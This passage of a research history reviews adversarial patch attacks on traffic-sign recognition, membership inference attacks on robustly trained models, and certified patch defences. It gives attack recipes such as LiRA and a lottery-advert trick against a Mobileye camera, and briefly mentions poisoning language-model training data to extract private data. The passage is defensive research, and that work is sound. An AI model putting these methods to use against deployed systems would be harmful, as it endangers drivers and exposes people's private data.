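Sitawarin returned to the question at Berkeley with *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for adversarial patches. Mittal's group had begun building certified defenses against these patches in 2020. *REAP* contains 14,651 real signs in street photographs from around the world. For each sign, the team worked out how a patch would look from that camera position and in that light, then drew it onto the photograph. They checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a real sign with and without a printed patch.

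Existing attacks failed on most of the pictures in *REAP*, although they had almost always succeeded on simpler benchmarks. Success on synthetic signs did not reliably predict success on the realistic ones. Adversarial training stopped nearly all the attacks and only slightly reduced ordinary accuracy. Lighting and the position of the patch affected the results most, and perspective somewhat less. Brightness had hardly mattered in *DARTS*, which simulated lighting only by adding a constant to every pixel value, whereas *REAP* also adjusts the contrast to match each photograph. Part of the earlier confidence in physical attacks may have come from simulations that made the attacks too easy.

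Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop a car from detecting a sign, on four cars of recent model years from popular brands. They designed the stickers to fool two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. In an empty rooftop car park, they drove at each sign three times at 5 miles an hour. Of 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, 28 never worked. The other two, one of which was a version of the Eykholt team's attack, worked every time, but only on stop signs and with the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

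One cause may be that three of the four cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed a parked car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove past the spot. The car still acted as if the sign were there. A hiding attack against such a car must therefore succeed every time the car could detect the sign. An appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, needs to succeed only once. If a car had ten independent chances to detect a sign and each attack worked half the time on each chance, a hiding attack would succeed in about one in a thousand approaches, while an appearing attack would succeed in all but about one in a thousand.

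The Princeton logos and discs are appearing attacks, so a memory of this kind would help them. Even the logo that fooled the program in only half of the frames might work. But Wang and colleagues did not test appearing attacks on the road, and a commercial detector may reject a logo that a circle finder accepts. The closest evidence from a commercial device comes from *bAdvertisement* (2022), which used a lottery advertisement to attack the Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance camera. The researchers changed one of the winning numbers from 35 to 30, because the device recognises 30 km/h signs but not 35 km/h ones, and reported that it could mistake numbers in the advertisement for real speed limits. The attack needed a picture that already looked like a sign, but no gradients or knowledge of the model.

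## 2019–2021: Robust models that leak their training data

Adversarial training defended against most of the altered signs and logos in *DARTS*. But *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) reported that such defenses usually make it easier to work out which pictures a network learned from, a drawback nobody had measured in detail. Reza Shokri, of the National University of Singapore, had led the team that introduced this kind of attack, called membership inference, against machine-learning classifiers in 2017.

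### What a model's mistakes reveal

The crudest membership attack ignores the model's confidence. The attacker guesses "member" if the model labels a record correctly and "non-member" if it doesn't. When half of the candidates are members, this gives

attack accuracy = ½ · (training accuracy) + ½ · (1 − test accuracy) = ½ + ½ · (training accuracy − test accuracy)

For example, one classifier of shopping records was 99.8% accurate on its training data and 80.9% accurate on new data. The attacker is right 59.5% of the time, which is 50% plus half of that 18.9-point gap.

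Adversarial training produces a much larger gap between training and test accuracy on altered pictures. The network has to give the right answer everywhere within ε of each training picture, which Song and colleagues compared to adding "virtual training points" around every real one. A large network can meet this requirement, but its resistance carries over poorly to new pictures. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 on the 255-point brightness scale, an adversarially trained network correctly labelled 96% of altered training pictures and only 47% of altered test pictures. The crude attack would be right about 75% of the time on these altered pictures, compared with 52.5% on ordinary pictures and an undefended network.

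Each training picture also has more influence on a robust network. Song and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-10 pictures from the training set, retrained the network and measured how much its confidence on those pictures changed. They did this six times, for 60 pictures in all, and found larger changes in the adversarially trained network than in the undefended one.

### Six defenses and two new attacks

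Song and colleagues ran the usual threshold attack, which guesses "member" when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and added two attacks that exploit the way robust models learn. In the first, the attacker alters the candidate picture using projected gradient descent, then applies the threshold to the altered version. The probability tends to stay high if the picture was in the training data, because the defense taught the model to classify slightly altered versions of it correctly, and tends to drop if the picture is new. The attacker needs exact or estimated gradients.

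The second attack works on verifiable defenses, which train a network using a bound on the worst loss within ε. The attacker computes the same bound for the candidate picture and compares the lowest probability the correct label could receive with the threshold. Both attacks assume that the attacker knows the defense, but a rough value of ε is enough.

The team tested three defenses that train on adversarial examples and three verifiable ones. Yale Face contains photographs of 38 people under different lighting, and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives the accuracy of the best threshold attack on each network.

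| Training method | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 55.85% | 57.12% | 57.43% |
| Projected gradient descent | 68.83% | 64.49% | 75.67% |
| Distributional | 64.07% | 59.49% | 67.16% |
| Difference-based | 65.59% | 58.83% | 67.08% |
| Duality (verifiable) | 64.48% | 50.58% | not tested |
| Abstract interpretation (verifiable) | 67.05% | 50.79% | not tested |
| Interval bounds (verifiable) | 76.05% | 52.67% | not tested |

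They chose each threshold to maximize accuracy, so these figures apply to a well-informed attacker. The largest increase was on Yale Face, where the attacker's advantage over guessing was about 4.5 times as large against the network defended with interval bounds as against the undefended one.

The paper concludes that all six defenses increase the risk, but on Fashion-MNIST the networks trained with verifiable defenses leaked less than the undefended network. Song and colleagues attributed this to poor fitting, since these networks labelled only 75% to 90% of their own training pictures correctly. To test this explanation, they trained a network with the duality method on a fifth of CIFAR-10, few enough pictures for it to fit well. The best attack reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for an undefended network trained on the same pictures.

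Training against larger perturbations leaked more about the training data when the network had enough capacity to fit them. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, raising ε from 2 to 4 and then 8 increased the best attack's accuracy from 66.5% to 72.4% and then 75.7%. Larger networks fitted the neighborhoods around training examples better and leaked more. With interval bounds, however, both robustness and leakage fell once the network became too large, because the bounds grew too loose for useful training.

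Song and colleagues left open whether robustness and privacy must conflict, though their own results suggest that they need not. On Fashion-MNIST, the network trained with interval bounds withstood projected gradient descent on 78% of test pictures, compared with 68% for the adversarially trained one, and leaked far less. Its ordinary accuracy was lower, at 86% instead of 91%. Adversarial training also leaked less with an added penalty that pulls the network's outputs for original and altered pictures together. The penalty cut the best attack's accuracy from 64.5% to 51.5% and ordinary accuracy to 87%. On Yale Face, however, the attacker's advantage with the same penalty was still more than twice that against the undefended network.

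### Thresholds in place of attack networks

In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal asked whether researchers were measuring membership leaks properly. Many papers tested a model by training a second neural network to use the model's outputs to tell members of the training set from non-members. If the researchers tune that network badly, the attack fails and the model looks private. Song and Mittal used simpler attacks that compare a single number with a threshold. That number could be the probability the model gives the correct label, or the entropy of its output, which measures how widely it spreads probability over the labels.

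Entropy is usually low for training records because the model is sure of them. It ignores the correct label, though, so a confident mistake looks the same as a confident success. Writing p(i) for the probability of label i and y for the correct label, Song and Mittal proposed a modified entropy:

Mentr = −(1 − p(y)) · log p(y) − [ sum over i ≠ y of p(i) · log(1 − p(i)) ]

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two labels, its ordinary entropy is 0.33 whichever label is correct. Its modified entropy is 0.02 if the favored label is correct and 4.14 if the other label is correct.

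To set the threshold, the attacker trains a shadow model on similar data to imitate the target, then finds the value that best separates the records the shadow model was trained on from those it wasn't. Song and Mittal used a separate threshold for each label, which improved accuracy by roughly one to four points on a classifier of Texas hospital records. Modified entropy always beat ordinary entropy but was seldom much better than the plain probability of the correct label. On the undefended shopping classifier, modified entropy and the plain probability both reached 67.1% accuracy.

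### Two published defenses, tested again

Nasr and colleagues had proposed adversarial regularization, which trains a classifier to label records correctly while misleading an attack network trained alongside it. They reported attack accuracies of 51.6% on the shopping data and 51.0% on the hospital data, close to guessing. Song and Mittal's attacks on the defended classifiers reached 59.5% and 58.6%. They also stopped training an undefended classifier early, when its accuracy was similar to the defended one's, and found that it leaked about as much, so the defense had little or no advantage over shorter training.

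MemGuard, by Jia and colleagues, adds noise to a model's output probabilities to disrupt an attack network, without changing the top label. Jia and colleagues had reported attack accuracy of 50.1% on records of places people had visited and 50.3% on the hospital data. Song and Mittal reached 69.1% and 74.2%. The crude attack based on mistakes was enough to reach 74.2%, because MemGuard leaves the model's mistakes unchanged. MemGuard did give some protection, as the best attacks on the undefended models had reached 81.1% and 79.4%.

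Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard against six attacks. Four took no account of the defense, and the other two assumed an attacker who didn't know exactly how it chose the noise. Song and Mittal argued that the attacker must be allowed to adapt to the defense by training shadow models with it already in place. They cited Carlini and Wagner's 2017 re-test as one reason, so Mittal was already applying its lesson to privacy before the group's work on backdoors.

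### A risk score for each record

An average over all records can conceal a few that are badly exposed. Song and Mittal defined a record's privacy risk score as the probability that it is a member, given the model's output. If members and non-members are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives

r = P(output | member) / [ P(output | member) + P(output | non-member) ]

They estimated both probabilities from a shadow model, using the modified entropies of records with the same label. If a value is three times as common among members as among non-members, a record with that value scores 0.75. They then grouped records by score and measured the share of members in each group. On the shopping classifiers, the scores had a root-mean-square error of 0.05 to 0.09, compared with about 0.25 for the outputs of an attack network.

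Every member scored below 0.8 on the undefended shopping classifier. Adversarial regularization lowered the scores on average but pushed a few members above 0.9, a harm that was not visible in the averages. An attacker who named only records scoring above 0.9 as members was right 83.3% of the time. These records made up 0.2% of the members, or about 40 people.

### SELENA, the group's own defense

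Song and Mittal then worked with Xinyu Tang, Mahloujifar and researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst on a defense called SELENA. *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) describes the defense, which makes a model respond to its training examples as if it had not been trained on them.

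The first stage, Split-AI, trains K models and excludes each training record from L of them, chosen at random. Suppose K is 5, L is 2, and record A is excluded from models 4 and 5. When someone submits A, the system recognises it as a training record and averages the outputs of models 4 and 5. For a record outside the training set, it averages the outputs of the two models that excluded a randomly chosen training record. Either way, the output comes from models that never trained on the submitted record. Tang and colleagues proved that an attacker who submits a record once, unaltered, can do no better than guess whether it was in the training data.

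Other attackers can break Split-AI easily. An attacker can add a little noise to A, so that the system no longer matches it to a training record and may use models that trained on it. Submitting A repeatedly also reveals that it was in the training set, because its answer never changes, whereas the answer for a record outside the set does. The second stage therefore submits each training record to Split-AI once and trains a new model on the resulting probabilities instead of the original labels. Users can reach only this final model, and the developers can delete the rest.

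The team's tests of SELENA included an adaptive attacker who knows half of the training records. This attacker builds a separate Split-AI from them, estimates the probabilities that the final model learned from, and compares them with its actual outputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 labels, adaptive attacks raised the best attack accuracy against SELENA from 55.1% to 58.3%, compared with 74.8% against an undefended model. The best attack on adversarial regularization reached 59.0%, so SELENA was only slightly more private, but it classified 74.6% of new pictures correctly instead of 71.5%. On the shopping data, SELENA cut the best attack accuracy from 67.3% to 54.3% and classification accuracy from 83.2% to 79.3%. On the hospital data, it cut the best attack accuracy from 66.0% to 55.1% with no loss of classification accuracy.

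The usual alternative is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record can affect the model much. This method has a proof that covers every attack, but it reduced ordinary accuracy on the shopping data to 56.0%. SELENA's proof covers only a single direct query, and Tang and colleagues acknowledged that it can't extend to multiple queries on every dataset. SELENA also took 29.6 hours to train on CIFAR-100 with one graphics processor, compared with 1.8 hours for an undefended model.

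### The case against average accuracy

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that there was a weakness in how the group measured the success of both its attacks and its defenses. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while another has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously violates anyone's privacy.

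The problem affects real attacks too. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, an attack that labeled pictures "member" when their loss was low was right 60% of the time overall. It was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where its labels should have been most reliable. It was always right on the 1% with the highest loss, so it could reliably identify pictures that were absent from the training data but not those that were present.

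Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the true-positive rate, the share of members an attack finds, at a very low false-positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly accuses. They also built a stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA:

1. Train many shadow models, half with the candidate record and half without it.
2. Record the probability p that each gives to the correct label, rescaled as φ = log(p / (1 − p)) so that the values roughly follow a bell curve.
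3. Fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that didn't.
4. Submit the record to the target model and divide the height of the first curve at the resulting φ by the height of the second. A high ratio indicates a member.

Suppose φ averages 6 for a difficult picture when it is in the training set and 2 when it isn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target model gives 5 for that picture, membership is about 55 times as likely as non-membership. An easy picture might score 8 either way, so its score is not evidence of membership under LiRA, but an attack that used one threshold for every picture would label it a member.

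Carlini and colleagues re-tested Song and Mittal's modified-entropy attack on CIFAR-10. Its average accuracy was 59.5%, not far below LiRA's 63.8%. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found only 0.1% of members, no better than chance, while LiRA found 8.4%. With 25,000 members and as many non-members, that means Song and Mittal's attack correctly identifies about 25 members and LiRA about 2,100, each with about 25 false positives.

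Song and Mittal had also warned against relying on averages, and designed the risk score for confident attacks. But the score compares a record only with others that share its label, so it can't distinguish a non-member that is easy to classify from a member. They also assumed that half of the candidates were members. On the undefended hospital classifier, an attacker who flagged the records with the highest scores found 21.2% of members, and 85.4% of the flagged records were members, which implies a false-positive rate of 3.6%. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 6% of the flagged records would be members.

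The results on robust models are also averages. They show that adversarially trained models usually leak more overall, but not how many people an attacker could confidently identify.

### How researchers judge these attacks now

The standard test of a membership inference attack is now its true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, and SELENA held up reasonably well under it. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) reports that SELENA cut the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives from 12.46% to 1.72%. The paper's own attack defeats SELENA under a different threat model, in which the attacker supplies the code that developers use for training.

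Even this measure can hide harm if researchers average it over ordinary records. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) tested defenses on records chosen to resemble the most vulnerable ones, such as mislabelled pictures. The true-positive rate was 2 to more than 50 times as high as on a random sample. The ranking of the defenses also changed, and one that had seemed among the most private was the second worst on these records.

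LiRA's main drawback is the computation needed to train its shadow models. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) proposed comparing the candidate with many other records and counting how often the model's behavior favors the candidate being a member by a set margin. But *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (April 2026) still called LiRA the state of the art for attackers who can train enough shadow models.

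That condition is hard to meet for language models. Carlini and colleagues met it with a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, by training 256 shadow models. LiRA found 1.4% of the training sentences at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, although its average accuracy of 65.6% was higher than on CIFAR-10. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), researchers usually judge attacks on such models by the same low-false-positive measure, but training enough models for a reliable estimate is often impractical. Attacks that need less computation and don't adjust for the difficulty of each text have the same weakness as the loss threshold, because they confuse predictable text outside the training data with difficult text in it. All of these tests assume that the attacker doesn't alter the training data, but Princeton researchers later poisoned training data to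 make language models reveal private data.

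## 2020–2024: Certified defenses against adversarial patches

In 2020 Mittal's group returned to attacks on physical objects, this time to defend against them. The new work dealt with adversarial patches. Brown and colleagues had shown in 2017 that an attacker can print such a patch, put it into a scene and make a classifier output a chosen label. Instead of changing every pixel slightly, the attacker changes one small region without any limit on how much:

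x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ z

Here p is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, z holds the attacker's pixels, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The attacker chooses z and the position of the patch, which may lie on top of the object.

### From adaptive attacks to proofs

The first defenses tried to find the patch by its appearance. One detected the patch and removed it, and another, called local gradient smoothing, smoothed any suspicious region. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues write in *PatchGuard* (2020) that both were vulnerable to attackers who knew how they worked, as many defenses had been in 2017 and 2018. Chiang and colleagues then built the first certified defense against patches, which calculates bounds on the network's possible outputs under attack. It needs too much computation for large networks or large pictures. On CIFAR-10, it classified 47.8% of untampered pictures correctly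 and could guarantee the right answer on 30.8% when a patch covered 2.4% of the picture.

Xiang and his coauthors wanted guarantees of the same kind for larger images. For each image in a labelled test set, a separate program tries to prove that no patch allowed by the threat model can make the defended classifier give a wrong label. The certified accuracy is the share of images for which it succeeds. If the certified accuracy is 62%, no attacker within the threat model can push accuracy on the test set below 62%, even with access to the weights and code. An image without a certificate may still be safe, because failing to find a proof does not show that an attack exists.

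A valid proof makes it unnecessary to test the defense with adaptive attacks. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) therefore ran none in *PatchCleanser*, and they hoped that certificates would help end "the arms race between attackers and defenders".

David Wagner, who had helped to break the Princeton group's 2017 defense, co-wrote two papers on provable patch defenses in 2020, one on Clipped BagNet and one on Minority Reports. The group compared its own defenses with both.

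### PatchGuard

To find out why small patches are so effective, Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on 5,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. With a patch covering 3% of each picture, the network misclassified 99.9% of them.

ResNet-50 computes a grid of features, each describing part of the picture. It averages the features and uses the average to score each label. Because the scoring is linear, scoring each feature separately and then averaging the scores gives the same result, so the researchers could see which label each feature favored. The patch raised the share of features that favored a wrong label from 59.9% to 84.4%.

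The patch reached so many features because their receptive fields are large. A feature's receptive field is the region of pixels that can affect it. In ResNet-50 that region is 483 pixels square, larger than the whole image, so a patch almost anywhere lies within the receptive fields of most features, though it only weakly affects those centred far from it.

Averaging the features made the damage worse. On ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten labels, only 56.4% of the features in attacked pictures favored a wrong label, yet the network misclassified 99.1% of the pictures. The patch tended to create extremely large scores for the wrong label, and even a few such scores can dominate an average.

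PatchGuard addresses both weaknesses. First, it uses a network with small receptive fields, such as BagNet, which replaces many of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters. Let p be the width of the patch, r the width of a receptive field and s the distance between the centres of neighbouring fields, all in pixels. The patch can then affect at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. For the version called BagNet-17, r is 17 and s is 8. A patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of a picture 224 pixels square, can affect at most 6 features in each direction, or 36 out of 676.

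Second, PatchGuard replaces the plain average with a procedure called robust masking:

1. For each label, take the score that every feature gives it, and replace negative scores with zero.
2. Slide a window of w by w features over the grid and find the position where the scores add up to the most.
3. Set the scores inside that window to zero.
4. Add up the remaining scores, and output the label with the highest total.

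The algorithm can keep the window if its share of the total is below a threshold, but the researchers set the threshold to zero, so it removes a window for every label even when nobody has attacked the picture. On ImageNette, this lowered clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked pictures) by only half a percentage point.

The proof rests on a dilemma for the attacker. Take a row of five features and a patch that can affect only one of them. On the clean picture of a stop sign, the features give these scores:

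- "stop": 6, 5, 5, 4, 4
- "speed limit": 1, 0, 3, 1, 1

The attacker puts the patch over the first feature, lowers its "stop" score to 0 and raises its "speed limit" score to 100. Without a defense, "speed limit" wins by 105 to 18. Robust masking removes the 100, which leaves "speed limit" with 5. It also removes the largest remaining "stop" score, a 5, which leaves "stop" with 13, so "stop" wins.

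A stealthier attacker does no better. If the patch raises the first "speed limit" score only to 3, matching the largest genuine score, the total is 8. The defense removes a 3, which again leaves 5. In general, suppose the wrong label's scores add up to t outside the patch and e inside it. The defense removes the window with the largest sum, so it removes at least e and leaves at most t.

An attacker can lower the correct label's total most by erasing every score under the patch. The defense then removes the highest-scoring window that remains. For each patch position, the certification program compares the resulting minimum for the correct label with the maximum for each wrong label. In the example, "stop" keeps at least 13 and "speed limit" at most 6 wherever the patch goes, so the program issues a certificate.

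If the "stop" scores were 12, 10, 1, 1 and 0, their total would be the same, but there would be no certificate. The patch could erase the 12, the defense would remove the 10, and "stop" would be left with 2 against 5. The guarantee therefore holds only when the evidence for the right label is spread across the picture. Xiang later applied the same idea to language models that retrieve documents, where the attacker controls a few documents instead of a few features.

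On ImageNette, with a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchGuard reached 95.0% clean accuracy and 86.7% certified accuracy. With a 3% patch, its certified accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 45.9% for Clipped BagNet. Clipped BagNet limits each feature's score to a narrow range but keeps the attacker's scores in the total, while PatchGuard removes them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robust masking, though, because PatchGuard also built its certification analysis into training, while Clipped BagNet used ordinary training.

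The results on full ImageNet were much weaker, with 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy for a patch covering 2% of the image. An undefended ResNet-50 reached 76.1% clean accuracy. Nearly all of the loss in clean accuracy came from the small receptive fields, since BagNet alone reached only 56.5%.

### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser avoids that loss by covering parts of the picture before any network processes it, so it works with any classifier. If a mask hides the whole patch, the classifier receives a picture with no trace of the attack and will probably label it correctly. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the defense has to try masks in many places and choose which of the resulting labels to trust.

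The first requirement is a covering set, a set of masks in which at least one hides the entire patch, wherever it is. Suppose the picture is 224 pixels wide, the patch is at most 32, and the defender can use six mask positions in each direction. Xiang and colleagues space the masks ⌈(224 − 32 + 1)/6⌉ = 33 pixels apart and make each one 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A 32-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, the last pixel of the first mask, and one that starts at pixel 33 falls inside the second. In two dimensions this gives 36 square masks, each hiding about 8% of the picture.

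The classifier then labels the picture once under each mask. If all 36 labels match, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, it checks each label that differs from the majority. It keeps the mask that produced that label, adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and has the classifier label the picture again each time. If all the new labels match the minority label, PatchCleanser returns it. If no minority label passes this check, PatchCleanser returns the majority label.

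A patch might make a classifier label a stop sign "speed limit" under 34 of the masks. Another mask hides the patch, and the label is "stop". One more leaves the patch visible, and the attacker has designed the patch to produce "yield" there as a decoy. When PatchCleanser tests "yield" by adding second masks, one of them hides the patch and the label changes to "stop", so PatchCleanser rejects "yield". When it tests "stop", the patch is already hidden, and the second masks only cover more of an ordinary stop sign. The label stays "stop" under all of them, so PatchCleanser returns it.

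The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks from the set. If it does, the defense can't return a wrong label, for three reasons:

- Some mask hides the patch, and the answer under it is correct. The first-round answers therefore can't all agree on a wrong label.
- A wrong minority answer always fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the correct label.
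- If the majority answer is wrong, the correct answer is in the minority. It passes the second round, because its mask has already hidden the patch and each second mask produces a pair on which the classifier is correct.

Certifying one picture with 36 masks takes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 predictions, because the order of two masks makes no difference and a mask may be paired with itself. Everyday use takes fewer. It needs 36 predictions if all the first-round predictions agree, and another 35 if one differs from the rest.

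On ImageNet, PatchCleanser kept nearly all of a vision transformer's accuracy on clean pictures. This type of network divides the picture into blocks and relates each block to all the others. Without the defense, it was right on 84.8% of clean pictures. With the defense set for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the picture, clean accuracy was 84.1%, 83.9% and 83.8%, and certified accuracy was 66.4%, 62.1% and 59.0%. The certified accuracy for 2% patches was higher than the clean accuracy of every earlier certified defense the researchers compared. With a convolutional network, certified accuracy for 2% patches was 53.0%.

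These guarantees hold only if the masks are sized for a patch at least as large as the real one, so overestimating the patch's size is safer than underestimating it. Setting the masks for four times the real area barely changed clean accuracy, though certified accuracy gradually fell. Against a patch 112 pixels square, a quarter of the picture, certified accuracy was only 20.5%.

An attacker can also vary the patch's shape. If any rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture is allowed, the attacker can choose a thin strip that extends beyond a square mask. Xiang and colleagues showed that six rectangles, from 5 by 224 pixels to 224 by 5, are enough to cover all such strips, and built masks for all six. Defending against all these shapes lowered certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet pictures to 49.8%, from 68.2% for a square patch.

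Certifying against two patches is harder, because each "mask" must then be a pair of masks and the classifier must answer correctly under every combination of four. With 36 basic masks, that would require 82,251 predictions for one picture. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% patches, compared with 63.2% against one 2% patch. Being limited to one small patch is a serious restriction for traffic signs. The Princeton posters of 2018 changed the whole face of the sign, and Eykholt's team used several stickers, so such a certificate would have covered neither attack.

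A system can have a stronger guarantee if it may refuse to answer. Minority Reports raises an alarm when the answers under different masks disagree, and with the same masks it reached up to 74.3% certified accuracy for a 2% patch. But an attacker can make it raise the alarm every time, which is a problem for a car with no driver to take over.

### Hiding an object from a detector

A classifier assigns one label to a whole picture. A car or a security camera needs an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it. The attacker's simplest aim against a detector is to hide an object, such as a pedestrian, so that the detector draws no box around it.

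DetectorGuard, which Xiang and Mittal published in 2021, runs an ordinary detector beside a PatchGuard-style robust classifier. The classifier slides over the image and marks places that seem to contain an object. If it marks a place where the detector has drawn no box, DetectorGuard raises an alarm. Otherwise it returns the detector's boxes unchanged, so the classifier's low accuracy does little harm on clean images. DetectorGuard guarantees that an attacker can't hide a certified object without setting off the alarm, but an attacker can still set off alarms on purpose.

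ObjectSeeker, from the following year, recovers the hidden object. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the picture and, for each line, blanks out first one side and then the other. Any line that misses the patch leaves the whole patch on one side, so one of the two partly blank pictures doesn't contain it. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on all of these pictures and on the original, then merges the boxes. The defender doesn't have to estimate the patch's size to run it, although each certificate still applies to patches of a stated size. Like DetectorGuard, it protects against attacks that hide objects but not against attacks that make false objects appear, which a car's memory for signs makes easier.

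Many researchers still work on detector defenses without proofs, and adaptive attacks are still the test of which ones work. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that an attacker can get past local gradient smoothing by adding a term for patch smoothness to the loss. A newer defense called SAC was also easy to defeat, but another, called PAD, remained robust to the attacks in the study.

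### The price in computation

With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per ImageNet picture. Using fewer masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds, but each mask had to hide more of the picture, and certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. PatchGuard took 44 milliseconds because it needs only one pass through a network.

*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combined the two designs by splitting a network at some layer. The part before the split runs once and has small receptive fields, so the patch can corrupt only a limited region of the resulting feature grid. Double masking then covers regions of that grid, and only the part after the split runs again for each mask. If the split comes before the first layer, PatchCURE becomes PatchCleanser. A later split leaves less of the network to rerun, and a split at the very end makes the defense almost as fast as an undefended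 network.

To give a vision transformer small receptive fields, they let each block of the picture exchange information only with a small group of other blocks. They also randomly masked the network's features during training so that it learned to handle missing information.

The table compares certified defenses on ImageNet against one square patch covering 2% of the image, using results reported by Xiang and colleagues. De-randomized smoothing classifies many narrow strips of the image separately and takes a majority vote. Smoothed ViT, ViP and ECViT adapt that method to vision transformers. BagCert combines a modified BagNet with a vote. For methods with several versions, the table gives the one with the highest certified accuracy, except for PatchCURE, which is represented by a version built for speed.

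| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 181.5 |
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181.4 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| Smoothed ViT | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| ViP | 75.8% | 40.4% | 0.8 |
| ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.25 |
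| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE (fast version) | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |

PatchCleanser's figures are slightly lower than in its own paper, where the researchers trained the networks on extra data. The fast version of PatchCURE beats every rival except PatchCleanser and runs about 90 times as fast as PatchCleanser.

PatchCURE's intermediate settings are less impressive. Moving the split from the last layer to before the first, with the same receptive fields, cut the speed from 190 images per second to 20 but raised certified accuracy only from 44.2% to 47.8%. Most of the remaining gap to PatchCleanser came from the size of the receptive fields, and closing that gap reduced the speed to 2 images per second. One version of PatchCURE reached 53.8% certified accuracy at 8.3 images per second, while a faster setting of PatchCleanser reached 55.1% at 12.5. The fast versions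 of PatchCURE are also more sensitive to larger patches.

### Certified patch defense in 2025 and 2026

Newer papers still extend double masking or try to beat it. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapted it to classifiers that assign several labels to one image. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim that one round of masking is enough. Their masks overlap so that each possible patch is hidden by six different masks. If the classifier's predictions on the masked images disagree and some label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. They report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

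The paper doesn't adequately justify that figure. Its theorems prove that enough masks hide the patch, but not that the voting rule then returns the correct label. Suppose the patch leaves the classifier correct under one mask that fails to hide it, but forces the same wrong label under every other mask that fails. The correct label then appears seven times, so the rule returns the majority label, which is wrong. Such a patch may not exist for a given picture, but a certificate has to rule it out. PatchCleanser uses its second round to separate the genuine label from labels the attacker controls.

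The claimed saving in computation is doubtful too. For this patch, Lyu and colleagues use masks 48 pixels wide, which hide less of the picture than PatchCleanser's masks, but more of them are needed. Their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 predictions per picture, more than the 666 PatchCleanser needs for a certificate.

Another weakness is that PatchCleanser certifies clean pictures whose correct labels the researchers already know, so certified accuracy is an estimate of how the defense will do in use. A car has neither the correct label nor any assurance that the picture is clean. It could check whether every pair of masks gives the same answer as the unmasked picture. But Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that this check always fails when a patch has fooled the undefended classifier on a picture that was certified when clean, because some mask hides the patch and restores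 the correct label, which differs from the unmasked answer. PatchCleanser still returns the correct label in that case, but the car can't confirm that the label is guaranteed.

Their own method applies up to four masks and uses different tests for clean and patched pictures. They report that, with a patch 16 pixels wide, covering about 0.5% of the picture, it certified 35.1% of patched ImageNet pictures, while PatchCURE certified none. The proof assumes that every picture either is clean or has a single patch of limited size.

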